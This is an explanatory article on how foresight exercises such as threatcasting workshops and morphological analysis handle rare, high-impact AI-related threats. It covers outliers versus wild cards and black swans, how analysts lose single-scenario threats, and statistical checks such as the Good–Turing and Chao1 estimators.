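# Outlier Scenarios in AI Foresight: Judging and Planning for Rare, High-Impact Threats

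## Outliers, wild cards and black swans: the basic ideas

A foresight exercise is a structured way to describe several possible futures and work out what to do about them, usually without saying how probable each one is. Governments, armed forces and companies run such exercises on many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The Centre chose them partly for their variety, as starting points for testing policies.

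Fraunhofer ISI (2026), a German research institute, defines forecasting as projecting future developments from past data and observations, and warns readers not to confuse it with foresight. Some forecasters rely more on judgement than on data, but they too may end with a statement such as "there is a 5% chance of this by 2030", which later events can support or count against. A scenario contains no such statement. Brown (2021), in *Thinking Like a Futurist*, a dissertation on foresight methods, follows the University of Houston in describing foresight as a search for a range of plausible futures and for the signs that would show which one is unfolding. A foresight exercise therefore cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. It may still have led to good preparations if none of its scenarios comes true, and a scenario coming true is poor evidence of skill on its own.

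In May 2017, 47 people from the military, government, universities and industry met at Arizona State University to imagine how adversaries might use AI as a weapon ten years later. They used threatcasting, a method in which small groups write the story of a person experiencing a threat and then work backwards to possible actions. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reports that they produced 22 threat futures. One of the stories serves here as an example for the basic terms. In it, a Nigerian mother's infant son dies after AI doctors diagnose sickle cell disease and no treatment works. She learns that babies are dying in the same way across the country, and that the AI doctors are far less reliable than everyone believed.

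The whole story, including the events that lead to the deaths, is a scenario. The threat is the hidden flaw in a diagnostic system that a whole country trusts. Brown defines a threat broadly, as an unwanted future that would put someone's well-being, livelihood, safety, freedom or existence at great risk. A solution is an action that participants propose to prevent the threat, limit its harm or recover from it. Here, a solution might be to require a laboratory test to confirm any AI diagnosis of a fatal disease.

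After the workshop, analysts look for themes that run through the stories. Johnson and colleagues settled on three: surveillance and coercion by AI, factories for AI weapons, and the careless destabilization of national security. An outlier is a threat that appears in only one scenario of an exercise and fits none of the themes shared by the others. The threat of the failing doctors would be an outlier if no other group had written about medical AI and it fitted none of the three themes. A story about criminals who use AI to blackmail bank employees would not be an outlier, even if only one group wrote it, because it belongs under surveillance and coercion.

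### Three meanings of "rare"

An outlier is rare only in the sense that a single group wrote it down. Being an outlier, being improbable and being surprising to everyone are easily confused, but an event can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Brown took part in a workshop on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction while COVID-19 cases were rising. Eleven of the fifteen scenarios from its first round involved a weaponized virus. Attacks with engineered viruses are very rare in the world but were common in that set of scenarios, and nobody in the workshop would have found one surprising.

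One group in fifteen might write about a power cut that stops an automated warehouse. Power cuts happen every day, and warehouse managers expect them. The threat is rare only in the set of scenarios, perhaps because the other groups thought it too dull to write about.

A scenario can also be surprising without being rare. Brown's work on extremism mentions "swatting", the practice of tricking emergency services into responding to an invented threat. American police know it well, but an analyst who had never heard of it would be startled by it even if it appeared in half the stories in a set. Brown calls this experiential novelty, meaning that something is new to the analyst but not necessarily to anyone else.

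Planners have to check the three properties in different ways. Records of past events help planners estimate how often something happens in the world. They can count how often it appears in a set of scenarios, but to learn whether it is surprising, they have to ask particular people what they expected. *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (Leidner, 2015) warns against a related mistake, treating the number of times people mention a business risk as a measure of its probability. Mentions can be informative, as when reports of unrest multiply before a civil war. But frequent discussion can also mean that people have studied a danger closely and understand it, which may make it less likely to cause harm.

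### Black swans

The best-known term in this area concerns surprise. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they encountered black ones in Australia. Taleb, in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the book *The Black Swan*, borrows the bird as a name for events with three attributes:

1. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
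2. It has an extreme impact.
3. Once it has happened, people construct explanations that make it seem predictable.

Taleb also calls such an event an "outlier" because it lies outside what an observer expects. This can be confused with an outlier in a foresight exercise, which is a scenario that its writers have thought of but that falls outside the themes of the other scenarios.

The attribute about explanations can only be confirmed after the event, so nobody can establish in advance that a threat in a scenario report is a black swan. Taleb adds that no event is an "objective" black swan for all observers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

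Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so writing it into a scenario changes its status for those who read the scenario. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight*, point out that an "unknown unknown" stops being one as soon as somebody identifies it for analysis. In their view, foresight can at best offer invented stand-ins for the truly unknown. People who have read the story of the failing AI doctors can no longer say they had never imagined such a failure, but the same event could still be a black swan for a hospital director who never saw the report.

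How much protection this gives is debatable. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), the FBI and the US aviation regulator had received warnings before September 11, 2001 about aircraft being used as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. This complicates Taleb's claim that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on September 10, fighter planes and locked cockpit doors would have prevented the attack. His other example, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, is more convincing. A warning system and emptier coastlines would have reduced the damage, even though foreknowledge would not have stopped the wave.

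Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) give this gap between belief and reality a mathematical form in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper on AI safety. Their model contains two versions of the same decision problem, one with the true probabilities and rewards and one with those that people perceive. They argue that black swans don't have to come from a changing environment, as is commonly assumed. One can also arise in an unchanging world when people treat an event with a small but real probability as impossible and overestimate what they stand to gain. Their main illustration is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, in which, they say, only investors' perception of the bank changed in the last 72 hours. The collapse had been building for months, so an example drawn from its last three days proves little. The distinction between true and perceived probabilities is still useful, because it separates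 an event nobody has thought of from one that people have thought of and wrongly dismissed.

### Wild cards and grey swans

A wild card is a high-impact event that someone has named in advance and that people judge unlikely. Hauptman and Steinmüller trace the concept to a 1992 publication by three research institutes in France, Denmark and the United States, which applied it mainly to business. They define the likelihood as low "at least as currently perceived by most people", so this term too depends partly on opinion. The failure of the AI doctors would be a wild card if readers thought it improbable. The warehouse power cut could be an outlier but would not be a wild card.

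A grey swan is an extreme event that people can partly take into account but whose probability and size they cannot calculate precisely. Taleb's *Glossary* to *The Black Swan* gives earthquakes, stock market crashes and blockbuster books as examples, all of which have happened many times. A wild card, by contrast, may never have happened before. A great earthquake in a particular city can be both a wild card and a grey swan, but an unprecedented kind of AI failure fits the term "wild card" much better than "grey swan".

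Specialists disagree on how the terms relate. Hauptman and Steinmüller say that wild cards are not black swans. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, treats black swans as the type of wild card that no method can detect in advance. Bengston's other types are events that experts already expect, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and events that a determined search might have revealed, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. Specialists also disagree on whether a wild card must be improbable. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, defines wild cards by the speed of the change and observes that many published examples do not fit the usual definition.

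Articles written for planners often ignore these differences. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) describes wildcards as high-impact, low-probability events "also called 'black swan' or 'long tail' events". Its examples include solar flares that destroy satellite communications and quantum computers that break today's encryption. None of these events can be a black swan in Taleb's sense for someone who has read about them in the article.

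Using "black swan" loosely can do practical harm. In *Recognizing When Black Swans Aren't*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries, Werther (2013) accepts that current methods cannot predict some events, but argues that people wrongly apply the label to many that are merely rare and large. Planners who accept the label have a reason to stop looking for evidence. It is therefore better to call a threat in a scenario a "wild card" and keep "black swan" for events that a particular group of people did not foresee.

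### Known odds, unknown odds and missing outcomes

In the simplest situation, a planner knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the example of an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so on average the policy costs more than it saves. An insurer can calculate a figure like 1% from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. If 100 of 10,000 comparable buildings burned in a year, the frequency is 1%.

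Often the outcomes are clear but the probabilities are not. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the loss at 1% and another at 2%. At 2% the expected loss is 20, and the policy is worth buying. The break-even point is 1.5%, and without a good reference class the experts may be unable to settle whether the true chance is above or below it. More data does not always help. The *Glossary* describes a circular problem in which one needs data to discover how probabilities are distributed, but needs to know the distribution to tell how much data is enough. This matters most for extreme events, since a short record may contain none of them.

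Sometimes the list of outcomes is incomplete. If an analyst divides 100% among the listed outcomes, any missing outcome receives zero and the listed ones together receive too much. In a small example from Leidner, software that searched news reports for threats to companies listed civil unrest as a risk for Starbucks. This looked like an error until the evidence showed that student protesters had used one of the company's cafes as their base. Managers listing risks from scratch would probably not have thought of it.

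Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or cannot list all the outcomes. Most outliers in AI foresight exercises involve deep uncertainty. A scenario helps by adding an outcome to the list, but it does not provide that outcome's probability.

### Threats with little pattern

Planners may also describe an outlier as "weakly patterned", meaning that it has too few similar cases to give a dependable frequency, no recurring cause that would let an analyst reason from the conditions behind earlier events, and no trend to project forward. *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) similarly describes wild cards as sudden and unique incidents that can turn the course of a trend.

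By contrast, investigators of voice-cloning fraud can collect cases and compare how the criminals worked. The failing AI doctors are harder to classify. Errors in medical software have happened before, but a flaw that goes unnoticed across an entire country while children die has few close precedents, if any. How much of a pattern a threat has therefore depends partly on how broadly the planner describes it and how hard anyone has looked. COVID-19 surprised many people, yet, as Bengston notes, public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years.

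A planner who finds an outlier has to record it accurately, decide what it means that it appeared only once, estimate its probability, and check how accurate similar estimates have been. The planner can then test the proposed solutions, decide how much attention the outlier should get compared with more likely threats, prepare for it, and watch for signs that it is coming.

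## How foresight exercises produce, keep or lose an outlier

In a foresight exercise, participants fill in workbooks, analysts sort the contents into groups, and the published report presents a handful of themes. An outlier can drop out at any of these stages, so a planner who starts with the report may never learn that it existed. Threatcasting is a good example to study because the Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University usually publishes its data, and Brown, an Army officer who trained there, has described how its analysts work.

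### The misbehaving appliances

In August 2016 the Army Cyber Institute at West Point brought 25 people together for two days to imagine cyber threats ten years ahead. Johnson, in *A Widening Attack Plain*, presents one of the resulting stories as "A Case of Misbehaving Appliances". The plot, as Brown summarizes it, runs as follows:

1. Internet-connected refrigerators send out automatic requests for milk in enormous numbers.
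2. Supply-chain software responds by moving perishable goods ahead of less urgent freight.
3. One of the delayed shipments contains repair parts for a radiation detector at a New York City port.
4. While the detector is out of service, enemies of the United States smuggle in a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material.
5. They detonate it in the city.

The accounts differ about the first step. Johnson describes the flood of orders as an attack launched through the appliances, and so does Brown in a later chapter, but in Brown's first summary the enemies only take advantage of an opening. The difference affects the choice of solution, because better security for refrigerators would do little about an accidental flood of orders, while a rule that protects shipments of detector parts would help in both cases.

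An innovation group at Cisco, the network equipment company, then asked Johnson to develop the story further. The result was a comic, *Two Days after Tuesday*, which senior executives from Citibank, Cisco, DB Schenker, General Electric and Intel used in planning sessions. Brown cites this as evidence that threatcasting is useful. It shows that a single group's story can reach large companies, but he does not report that any of them changed how they handle automated orders.

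Brown calls the story an "evolutionary shift" rather than an outlier. He means a finding that permanently changes how planners see a threat. The main vulnerability in the story also falls under one of the two broad threats in Johnson's report, that systems tuned for efficiency are easy to hack. The story is therefore not an outlier under a strict definition, but it is still a good example of the problems outliers raise, because this particular chain of events came from one story and nobody can look up how often such a chain occurs.

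### From a question to a stack of stories

Brown adds a "Phase Zero" to threatcasting's four numbered phases because preparation is so important. In this phase, the organizers choose a topic, a research question and the decisions that the results should inform. Analysts set aside ideas that fall outside these limits, although Brown acknowledges that an outlier may be a reason to change them.

The organizers also choose the participants and experts, who supply all the data. Thirteen of the 25 participants in 2016 came from the institute that hosted the workshop. The others included a member of the New York Police Department and Chris Claremont, a writer of X-Men comics. Johnson and colleagues say that organizers pick a few participants "to be outliers", along with foresight professionals and young people. This seems a reasonable way to get unusual stories, but its effect is unknown. Brown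 observes that groups tend to write about similar futures and leaves the influence of their backgrounds to later research.

In Phase One, experts brief the participants. The 2017 workshop on weaponized AI had six, including the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the author Sam Harris. Small groups then make a numbered list of the points that interest them and roll dice to decide which ones their story must use. Brown says a group draws about three points, but the 2017 workbooks have six slots. The instructions are to pick quickly and not to worry if the points conflict.

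The dice widen the range of stories by giving groups different starting points, but two groups can also roll the same starting point. At least two of the 2017 groups drew "80/20 more important than ever", a phrase that neither workbook explains.

In Phase Two, the groups write their stories. In 2017 they had 15 minutes to invent the person and the threat, 10 for questions about the person's experience and 10 for questions about the attacker. One group invented Mohamed Nakabale, who runs control systems for the oil and gas industry in Uganda. Criminals or a business competitor tamper with the AI that controls production and siphon off amounts too small for him to notice. He discovers the theft only when random checks show that deliveries do not match what he asked for.

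In Phase Three, called backcasting, groups work backwards from the threat. They list "gates", actions that defenders control, and "flags", developments that defenders cannot control but should watch for. They also set objectives for the next four and eight years. The group that wrote about Uganda proposed more routine manual checks, government controls on national infrastructure, and strict oversight of the AI and the people who can alter it. It left the last two lines for gates blank. Another group wrote about a 14-year-old in a poor African country who is losing job opportunities to AI. The group's only objective for the later period was "cultural shaping of their vision of the future".

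Brown considers backcasting a weak point of threatcasting, because workshops give it too little time and participants prefer inventing threats to inventing solutions. The problem is worse for outliers, because analysts have only one group's short list of solutions to work with, rather than the six they could combine if six groups had described the same threat. For an exercise on information warfare, the lab held a second session at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where a small group of officers and academics spent a day on two of the stories and came up with five areas for action. An outlier that looks serious deserves a similar session.

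Groups usually repeat Phases Two and Three three or four times, with new dice rolls. The analysts then take over.

### How analysts sort the stories

In Phase Four, analysts go through the stories in three passes, called "summary", "finding meaning" and "finding novelty".

The summary pass prepares the raw material, which is workbooks of questions and short answers. Answers copied into a paragraph without their questions lose much of their meaning. Rewriting them as a story makes them clear again but can distort what the group meant. One analyst Brown interviewed aimed to "condense without smoothing".

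In the second pass, analysts label ideas and group similar labels. In the third, they turn the groups into general findings. Despite its name, "finding novelty" favors ideas that recur, since Brown describes its purpose as reaching findings that apply to all or most of the stories.

Brown's account of the workshop on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction shows how rare ideas can disappear when stories are grouped into themes. The participants wrote 44 stories, and Brown gave them labels such as "scaring as a tactic" and "compromising the supply chain of synbio industry programs" ("synbio" is synthetic biology, the engineering of living things). These labels each appeared only once or twice, so he put them under a broader heading, "it's always been about disruption". The team wanted a final list of five to seven themes and ended with three, one of which was "digital weapons of mass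 destabilization". A reader of the final list could not tell that anyone had written about suppliers to the synthetic biology industry.

Grouping stories can also reveal a pattern they share. In one story, a vaccine contaminates fisheries and causes a food shortage in Vietnam. In another, a fever spreads from cattle to people in Iran, and in a third, a false alarm about a radiological device causes panic in Memphis. Each might be an outlier by subject, but Brown noticed that in all of them harm spreads from one part of society to others, and called this "tipping the chain of attack". The appliance story would also fit this description. A planner concerned with cascading failures can use this finding, but an official responsible for fisheries still needs the original story.

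Brown writes that an outlier "often gets dropped in favor of more conspicuous ideas". The exceptions are outliers that are critical to understanding a threat nobody else is discussing, or so unusual that they need extra attention. He says none of the 44 stories contained such an outlier. He does not list the candidates, so readers would have to go back to the stories to check this judgement.

Elsewhere Brown says that analysts should highlight outliers that are "interesting (or dangerous) enough" and consider them separately. He suggests asking whether an outlier is just a product of its authors' wild curiosity, is mildly interesting, or points to something the analyst has missed. The analyst can then try labeling the material differently or consult a colleague. This advice is sensible but relies heavily on the analyst's taste and knowledge. One of his interviewees acknowledged that an outlier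 might fail to fit only because the analyst knows too little.

An odd story survived the selection process in a project on extremism in America. The analysts began with 122 stories from earlier workshops and kept 40. They excluded most stories about foreign states or ordinary criminals, but kept one in which a Mexican drug cartel pays state-supported Russian and Chinese hackers to manipulate social media so that young Americans will sell drugs. The idea behind that story, extremist action for profit, became the core of one of the project's three main findings.

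The same three analysts reached about 96% agreement on how to label the earlier stories, but only after "recalibrating" a couple of outliers. Disagreement about a story may be the first sign that it does not fit the themes, and that sign is lost if the analysts keep only the final label.

### What became of the 2017 stories

Accounts of Threatcasting West, the workshop on weaponized AI, differ on how many stories it produced. Johnson and colleagues count 22. Brown gives 23 in his text, but a table in his dissertation lists 22. A difference of one story hardly affects a theme, but it can matter for an outlier, which may consist of a single story.

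Johnson and colleagues retell eight of the futures as short fiction and put the raw workbooks in appendices. They write that "multiple" futures explored surveillance and coercion, but do not say how many futures support any of the three headline threats. Anyone looking for threats that appear only once therefore has to compare the workbooks.

The failing AI doctors in Nigeria show how much such a comparison depends on wording. In another of the retold stories, titled "Hacked Doctor" in the workbook, a doctor in rural Taiwan notices that her medical AI has recommended the wrong drug and begins to wonder who is behind it. If the threat is defined as "unsafe medical AI", at least two groups described it, so it is not an outlier. Under a more exact definition, the two stories describe different threats, because the Nigerian one concerns a flaw that nobody noticed and the Taiwanese one suggests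 deliberate tampering. Testing the AI before use might catch the flaw but would not stop someone from tampering with it later.

Some of the workbooks fit the report's themes easily. The story of the African teenager who cannot find work fits under "job loss", which the analysts found throughout the stories. So does the story of Miguel, an American high school student whose mother wants him to follow the traditional path from college to a career, even though he hears that AI will soon change it.

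The Ugandan oil theft is harder to classify. The attack is slow and a person discovers it, two features the analysts found in many of the stories. The group's call for manual checks also resembles the report's recommendation that people carry out spot inspections at ports that rely on AI for security. But stealing oil by altering control software is neither surveillance nor the manufacture of AI weapons. It could come under the remaining headline threat, "careless destabilization of national security", which covers AI's disruptive effects on the economy, society and culture. Almost any harm from AI would fit a theme that broad, so a report that uses it will have few outliers, however unusual the stories were. Before calling the oil theft an outlier, a planner would have to compare it with all the other workbooks and decide whether the broad theme is a useful description of it.

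### When most groups have the same idea

The workshop on weapons of mass destruction took place in Arizona in February 2020, with more than 60 participants. In the first round, 11 of the 15 stories were about viruses or similar agents. The facilitators worried that this would leave them unable to answer the client's question about the whole range of weapons, so they changed the instructions. In the second round, they asked for other kinds of weapon, and the groups wrote 15 stories that included radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. In the third, they asked for cyber threats with some element of mass destruction, and the groups wrote 14 more stories.

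Brown defends the decision on practical grounds, and it probably did keep the set from being mostly pandemics. He also argues that narrowing the subject cuts down on "creative and far-flung futures" and leaves those that are more probable. This argument is less convincing, because the facilitators had not estimated any probabilities and one would expect to find outliers among far-flung futures.

Changing the instructions also changes how to interpret the number of times a threat appears. A group that wrote about a nuclear weapon in the second round had been asked for something other than viruses. The four groups that avoided biological weapons in the first round did so without being asked, while most people in the room were thinking about a virus. These four groups' stories are worth examining separately, which is possible because Brown's spreadsheet records the round and group for every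 story.

### Consensus, votes and combinations

Other foresight methods lose outliers in different ways. The traditional form of Delphi, a method of questioning experts in several rounds, aims for consensus. As Brown describes it, the experts answer anonymously, learn how the group responded and answer again, and the organizers combine the answers statistically.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 40%. The median, or middle value, is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the fifth expert had said 3%. The mean is 9.2%, which isn't close to any of the five estimates. In the next round the fifth expert may move towards the others, even if nobody has answered the argument behind the 40%. Organizers can help preserve the outlier by asking for that argument and publishing the full range of estimates. Threatcasting borrows from Delphi, but its experts do not confer and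 it welcomes contradictory views. The pressure towards consensus comes later, when the analysts combine the experts' stories.

Voting is quicker and can be harder on outliers. For example, 45 people might form 15 groups of three. Each group writes one story, each person votes for three different stories, and the five most popular go forward. The average story gets nine votes, but one that only its authors support gets three. The totals also don't show why people voted as they did. Some may choose the most likely threat, others the worst, and others the best story. If organizers need a shortlist, they can reserve a place on it for a story that a few people strongly support.

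Morphological analysis begins with variables instead of stories. Analysts give each variable a few possible values and examine the combinations. The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its five AI scenarios of 2025. It kept nine of its initial 25 variables and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

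To save work, the team judged pairs and triplets of answers instead of whole combinations. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. For example, one rule says that an escalating AI race between the United States and China can't occur without automated AI research. The Centre describes four rules of this kind. If each removes every combination it covers, only 210 of the 512 remain.

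Some of the discarded futures were not improbable. The Centre left out those in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. (Its shorthand for this rule describes the opposite combination, apparently by mistake.)

Another rule seems to exclude more than the team intended. Where there is no international safety agreement, it excludes futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The Centre assumes these conditions cannot both hold, but by the definitions in its list of variables, they would if a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead of everyone else. Many governments would want to consider that future.

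Analysts can also lose an outlier when they choose variables. The Centre's original 25 variables included a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre left this out of the nine it kept because its main effect would be to make misaligned AI more likely. That may be a good reason to leave it out of the grid, but a government would have much less time to respond to such a jump than to gradual progress.

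Morphological analysis has an advantage over votes and clusters of stories. If the team publishes its rules, as the Centre did, a reader can find a discarded combination and restore it. The method can also produce combinations that no group would have thought of. But it only combines what is already on the list, and no set of answers to the nine questions would describe refrigerators that disable a radiation detector.

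### Language models as participants

Brown wrote in 2021 that a machine might someday conceive of future threats, but that discovering novelty was "a uniquely human trait". Language models can now write stories about future threats in minutes, and an organizer can tell a model to play a nurse, a hacker or a port official. Organizers can therefore easily run hundreds of simulated groups, but it is hard to know what it means when the groups agree.

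A hundred characters played by one model all draw on the same training, so they resemble one well-read participant playing a hundred parts. A threat that recurs in sixty of their stories may reflect a tendency of the model, and one that appears only once may result from the randomness in how models choose words rather than from a minority view. Organizers who use simulated participants should keep these stories separate from those written by people, and record the model, the instructions and the number of stories generated. A model may be more useful for checking the human participants' workbooks for threats that the analysts' themes leave out.

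### A record sheet for an outlier

Planners can guard against most of these losses by writing down a possible outlier in full before anyone groups the stories. One page is enough. The table below shows such a page for the appliance story. The assumptions follow from the plot, and the solution is only an illustration.

| Entry | What to write | The misbehaving appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Source group | Who wrote the story, their occupations, the date and the round | One group at a workshop of 25 people, West Point, August 2016 |
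| Prompts | The research question, expert briefings, dice results and any change of instructions, in full sentences | Cyber threats in 2026; expert briefings; the points the group drew by dice |
| Causal chain | Each step from the first event to the harm, and who or what causes it | Flood of milk orders; food takes priority; detector parts arrive late; bomb passes through the port; explosion |
| Assumptions | What must be true for each step to lead to the next | Software accepts the orders as real; nobody overrides the new priorities; the port has no spare detector and stays open |
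| Dissent | Who doubted which step, and why | To be filled in by asking the group |
| Proposed solution | The action, who would take it and which step it would interrupt | Freight companies give parts for safety equipment a priority that food orders cannot override |

The causal chain and the assumptions need the most care. "Hackers use refrigerators to attack New York" is memorable but omits the steps at which someone could intervene. Writing out the assumptions also shows where to look for evidence. For example, a port official could say within minutes whether a spare detector exists.

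Dissent is the entry most likely to be missing from the sheet. The 2017 workbooks have no space for it, so a story that three people believed looks the same as one that two of them thought absurd. The sheet should record whether participants were asked for objections, and any they raised. If analysts later place the story under a broader theme, they should add the theme's name and their reason to the sheet, and keep the original workbook with it.

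## What it means that a threat appears in only one scenario

If one scenario in 22 contains a threat, the 4.5% share shows how often groups in that exercise wrote about the threat, not how likely it is. The share depends on who attended, what the experts told them, which points the groups rolled and what was in the news, as in the workshop where 11 of the 15 first-round stories involved viruses. A workshop with more pipeline engineers would probably produce more stories about pipelines, even though the risk to pipelines would be the same.

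The share also depends on how fully groups fill in their workbooks. Brown observes that returning participants often answer every question, while newcomers may answer one or two at length and skip others. So some groups may discuss a threat without writing it down.

A single appearance does not show how readily people think of a threat. Suppose each of 22 scenarios independently has a 10% chance of containing it. The chance that it appears exactly once is 22 × 0.1 × 0.9²¹, or about 24%. If the chance per scenario is only 1%, that figure is still about 18%, so a planner who sees the threat once can hardly tell the two cases apart. A threat can also be missed by chance. If it has a 1 in 22 chance of appearing in each scenario, there is a 36% chance that it appears in none of them.

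### Six explanations and their checks

Several explanations can be true of the same outlier. The table applies them to the 2017 workshop story in which someone tampers with the AI that controls oil production in Uganda and steals amounts too small for the operator to notice.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the oil theft | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual prompt | Only this group rolled a point that led to oil | Compare the dice results, then give the same points to another group |
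| One expert's private knowledge | A member of the group has seen something similar at work | Ask who suggested the idea and why, then ask someone else with the same background |
| An error | Meters that the AI doesn't control would reveal the theft at once | Go through the causal chain with a specialist |
| A known threat in unfamiliar terms | Investigators know the scheme under another name | Describe it in plain words to people in the industry, and search incident records |
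| Coding that is too fine | An analyst has separated "oil theft" from "tampering with industrial AI" | Have a second analyst label all the stories again |
| A possibility the others missed | Other groups could have thought of it but did not | Ask a fresh group to derive the threat independently |

Comparing dice results and calling a specialist might take an afternoon, so planners should do both before they convene another group. The oil theft is partly familiar, since fraud investigators already use the term "salami slicing" for stealing many amounts too small to notice. Altering the AI that the operator relies on is less familiar. If a specialist finds an error in the story, the group may be able to repair it. For example, thieves who cannot fool an independent meter might bribe the person who reads it.

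Private knowledge is harder to check because the expert may be unable to reveal a source. A second expert can help, but two colleagues who heard the same rumor count as one source.

The second analyst should receive the workbooks and the label definitions, but not the first analyst's decisions. As with the two stories about medical AI, the count depends on how the analyst defines a threat. In one story from Brown's workshop on weapons of mass destruction, attackers take control of elderly patients' pacemakers and force them to commit random acts of violence. In another, a modified virus affects only the elderly, and the attackers demand payment for the cure. An analyst would count two types of threat here when labeling by weapon, but only one when labeling by victim.

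For the independent derivation, planners give new participants the original research question and briefings but not the story. If the new group also uses the original dice results, planners learn whether those results lead other people to the same threat. If the group rolls again, planners learn whether people can reach the threat by another route.

The closest evidence on how well this check works comes from hospitals. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong and rates the consequences. Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* describes a test in which two groups analyzed the same process. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, separate groups failed to reach similar conclusions about the potential failures or their severity. Groups that imagine events ten years ahead have far more freedom than groups studying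 an existing process, so they will probably agree even less.

If a new group doesn't think of an outlier threat, that is only weak evidence against it. Even if each group had a 10% chance of thinking of the threat, five new groups would all miss it 59% of the time. It is more informative if a new group does think of the threat, provided that nobody in the group had read the original scenario. That still would not show that the threat is likely, since two groups can share a mistaken idea.

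Planners can also compare an outlier with what happens in practice. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams analyze the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' maps of the process with what they observed directly, showed the findings to other health professionals, and checked them against the hospital trust's incident reports. To check the oil theft story, a planner could watch how operators check deliveries, show it to other engineers, and look for unexplained losses in company records.

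### New to the analyst, or new to everyone

Brown distinguishes experiential novelty, which may be new only to the analyst, from evolutionary novelty, which is a lasting change in understanding. He sees the second kind in the appliance story. Another example comes from the 2017 workshop, whose analysts concluded that a company developing AI for weapons would be indistinguishable from one developing AI for video games. If so, an inspector could not identify a weapons developer from its software work alone.

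To study how analysts notice novelty, Brown asked experienced threatcasters to think aloud while they worked. They paused when something struck them as new. One said "Oh, wow!" and another grunted "Huh…". Most did not know what had caused the pause, and they had to reread the transcript to realize that they had paused. Brown suggests that analysts write a note at that moment. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but whether an analyst pauses depends mainly on what that analyst already knows. One interviewee guessed that 50 out of 100 things might seem novel on a given day, and that somebody else would already have encountered almost all of them.

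Evolutionary novelty is meant to be a stricter category, but the signs Brown offers for it are also mostly reactions, such as discomfort or the feeling that a finding is "a door instead of a mirror". A newcomer may have these reactions constantly, while a tired specialist may never have them. Brown also gives the example of a 2020 report that concluded a country can be at war and at peace at the same time. Military writers had already been discussing similar conditions as "hybrid warfare" and the "grey zone", so an officer who knew that literature might have felt no shift.

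Brown's own comparison with patent law suggests a better test. Under patent law, an invention is not new if it has been published or if experts in the field consider it common knowledge. A planner can apply the same standard to an outlier by searching the literature and asking specialists. To find out whether the outlier changes how people understand the problem, the planner can check whether it contradicts an assumption in an existing plan and whether a decision would change as a result. The story of the misbehaving appliances would pass if a port's security plan assumed that food orders could not delay parts for its radiation detector.

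### What single appearances show about the whole set

If nearly every type of threat in an exercise appears in more than one scenario, the participants have probably covered most of what they would write about. If many types appear only once, others are probably still missing. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet caught.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate for this problem. If f1 is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of scenarios, the chance that the next scenario brings a new type is about f1/n. The estimate comes from treating each scenario in turn as the last to arrive. That scenario would have brought a new type only if no other scenario contained that type, which is true of f1 scenarios out of n.

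The bias-corrected Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of types, including those nobody has written about yet:

S + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

Here S is the number of types that have appeared and f2 is the number that have appeared twice.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if every type is equally likely to appear, as Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) assume in one derivation in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. If each type appears λ times on average and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, then the number of types that appear once (f1) is about λ times the number that never appear. The number that appear twice (f2) is about λ/2 times f1. Combining the two gives about f1²/(2f2) missing types. The corrected formula usually gives a somewhat smaller number and still works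 when no type has appeared twice.

### Real uses in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds random inputs to other software to find errors. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and each path through the code to a species. In 24 hours of testing an image-processing library, a fuzzer tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 95 divided by 124.8 million, or less than one in a million. Because no input had crashed the program, this was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one would expose a detectable vulnerability.

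Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, or 77.6% of the total by Böhme's formula, which implies a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the implied total was roughly 5,200. That was certainly too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week. The estimated total was then 5,408, which suggests that the 12-hour estimate was much too high.

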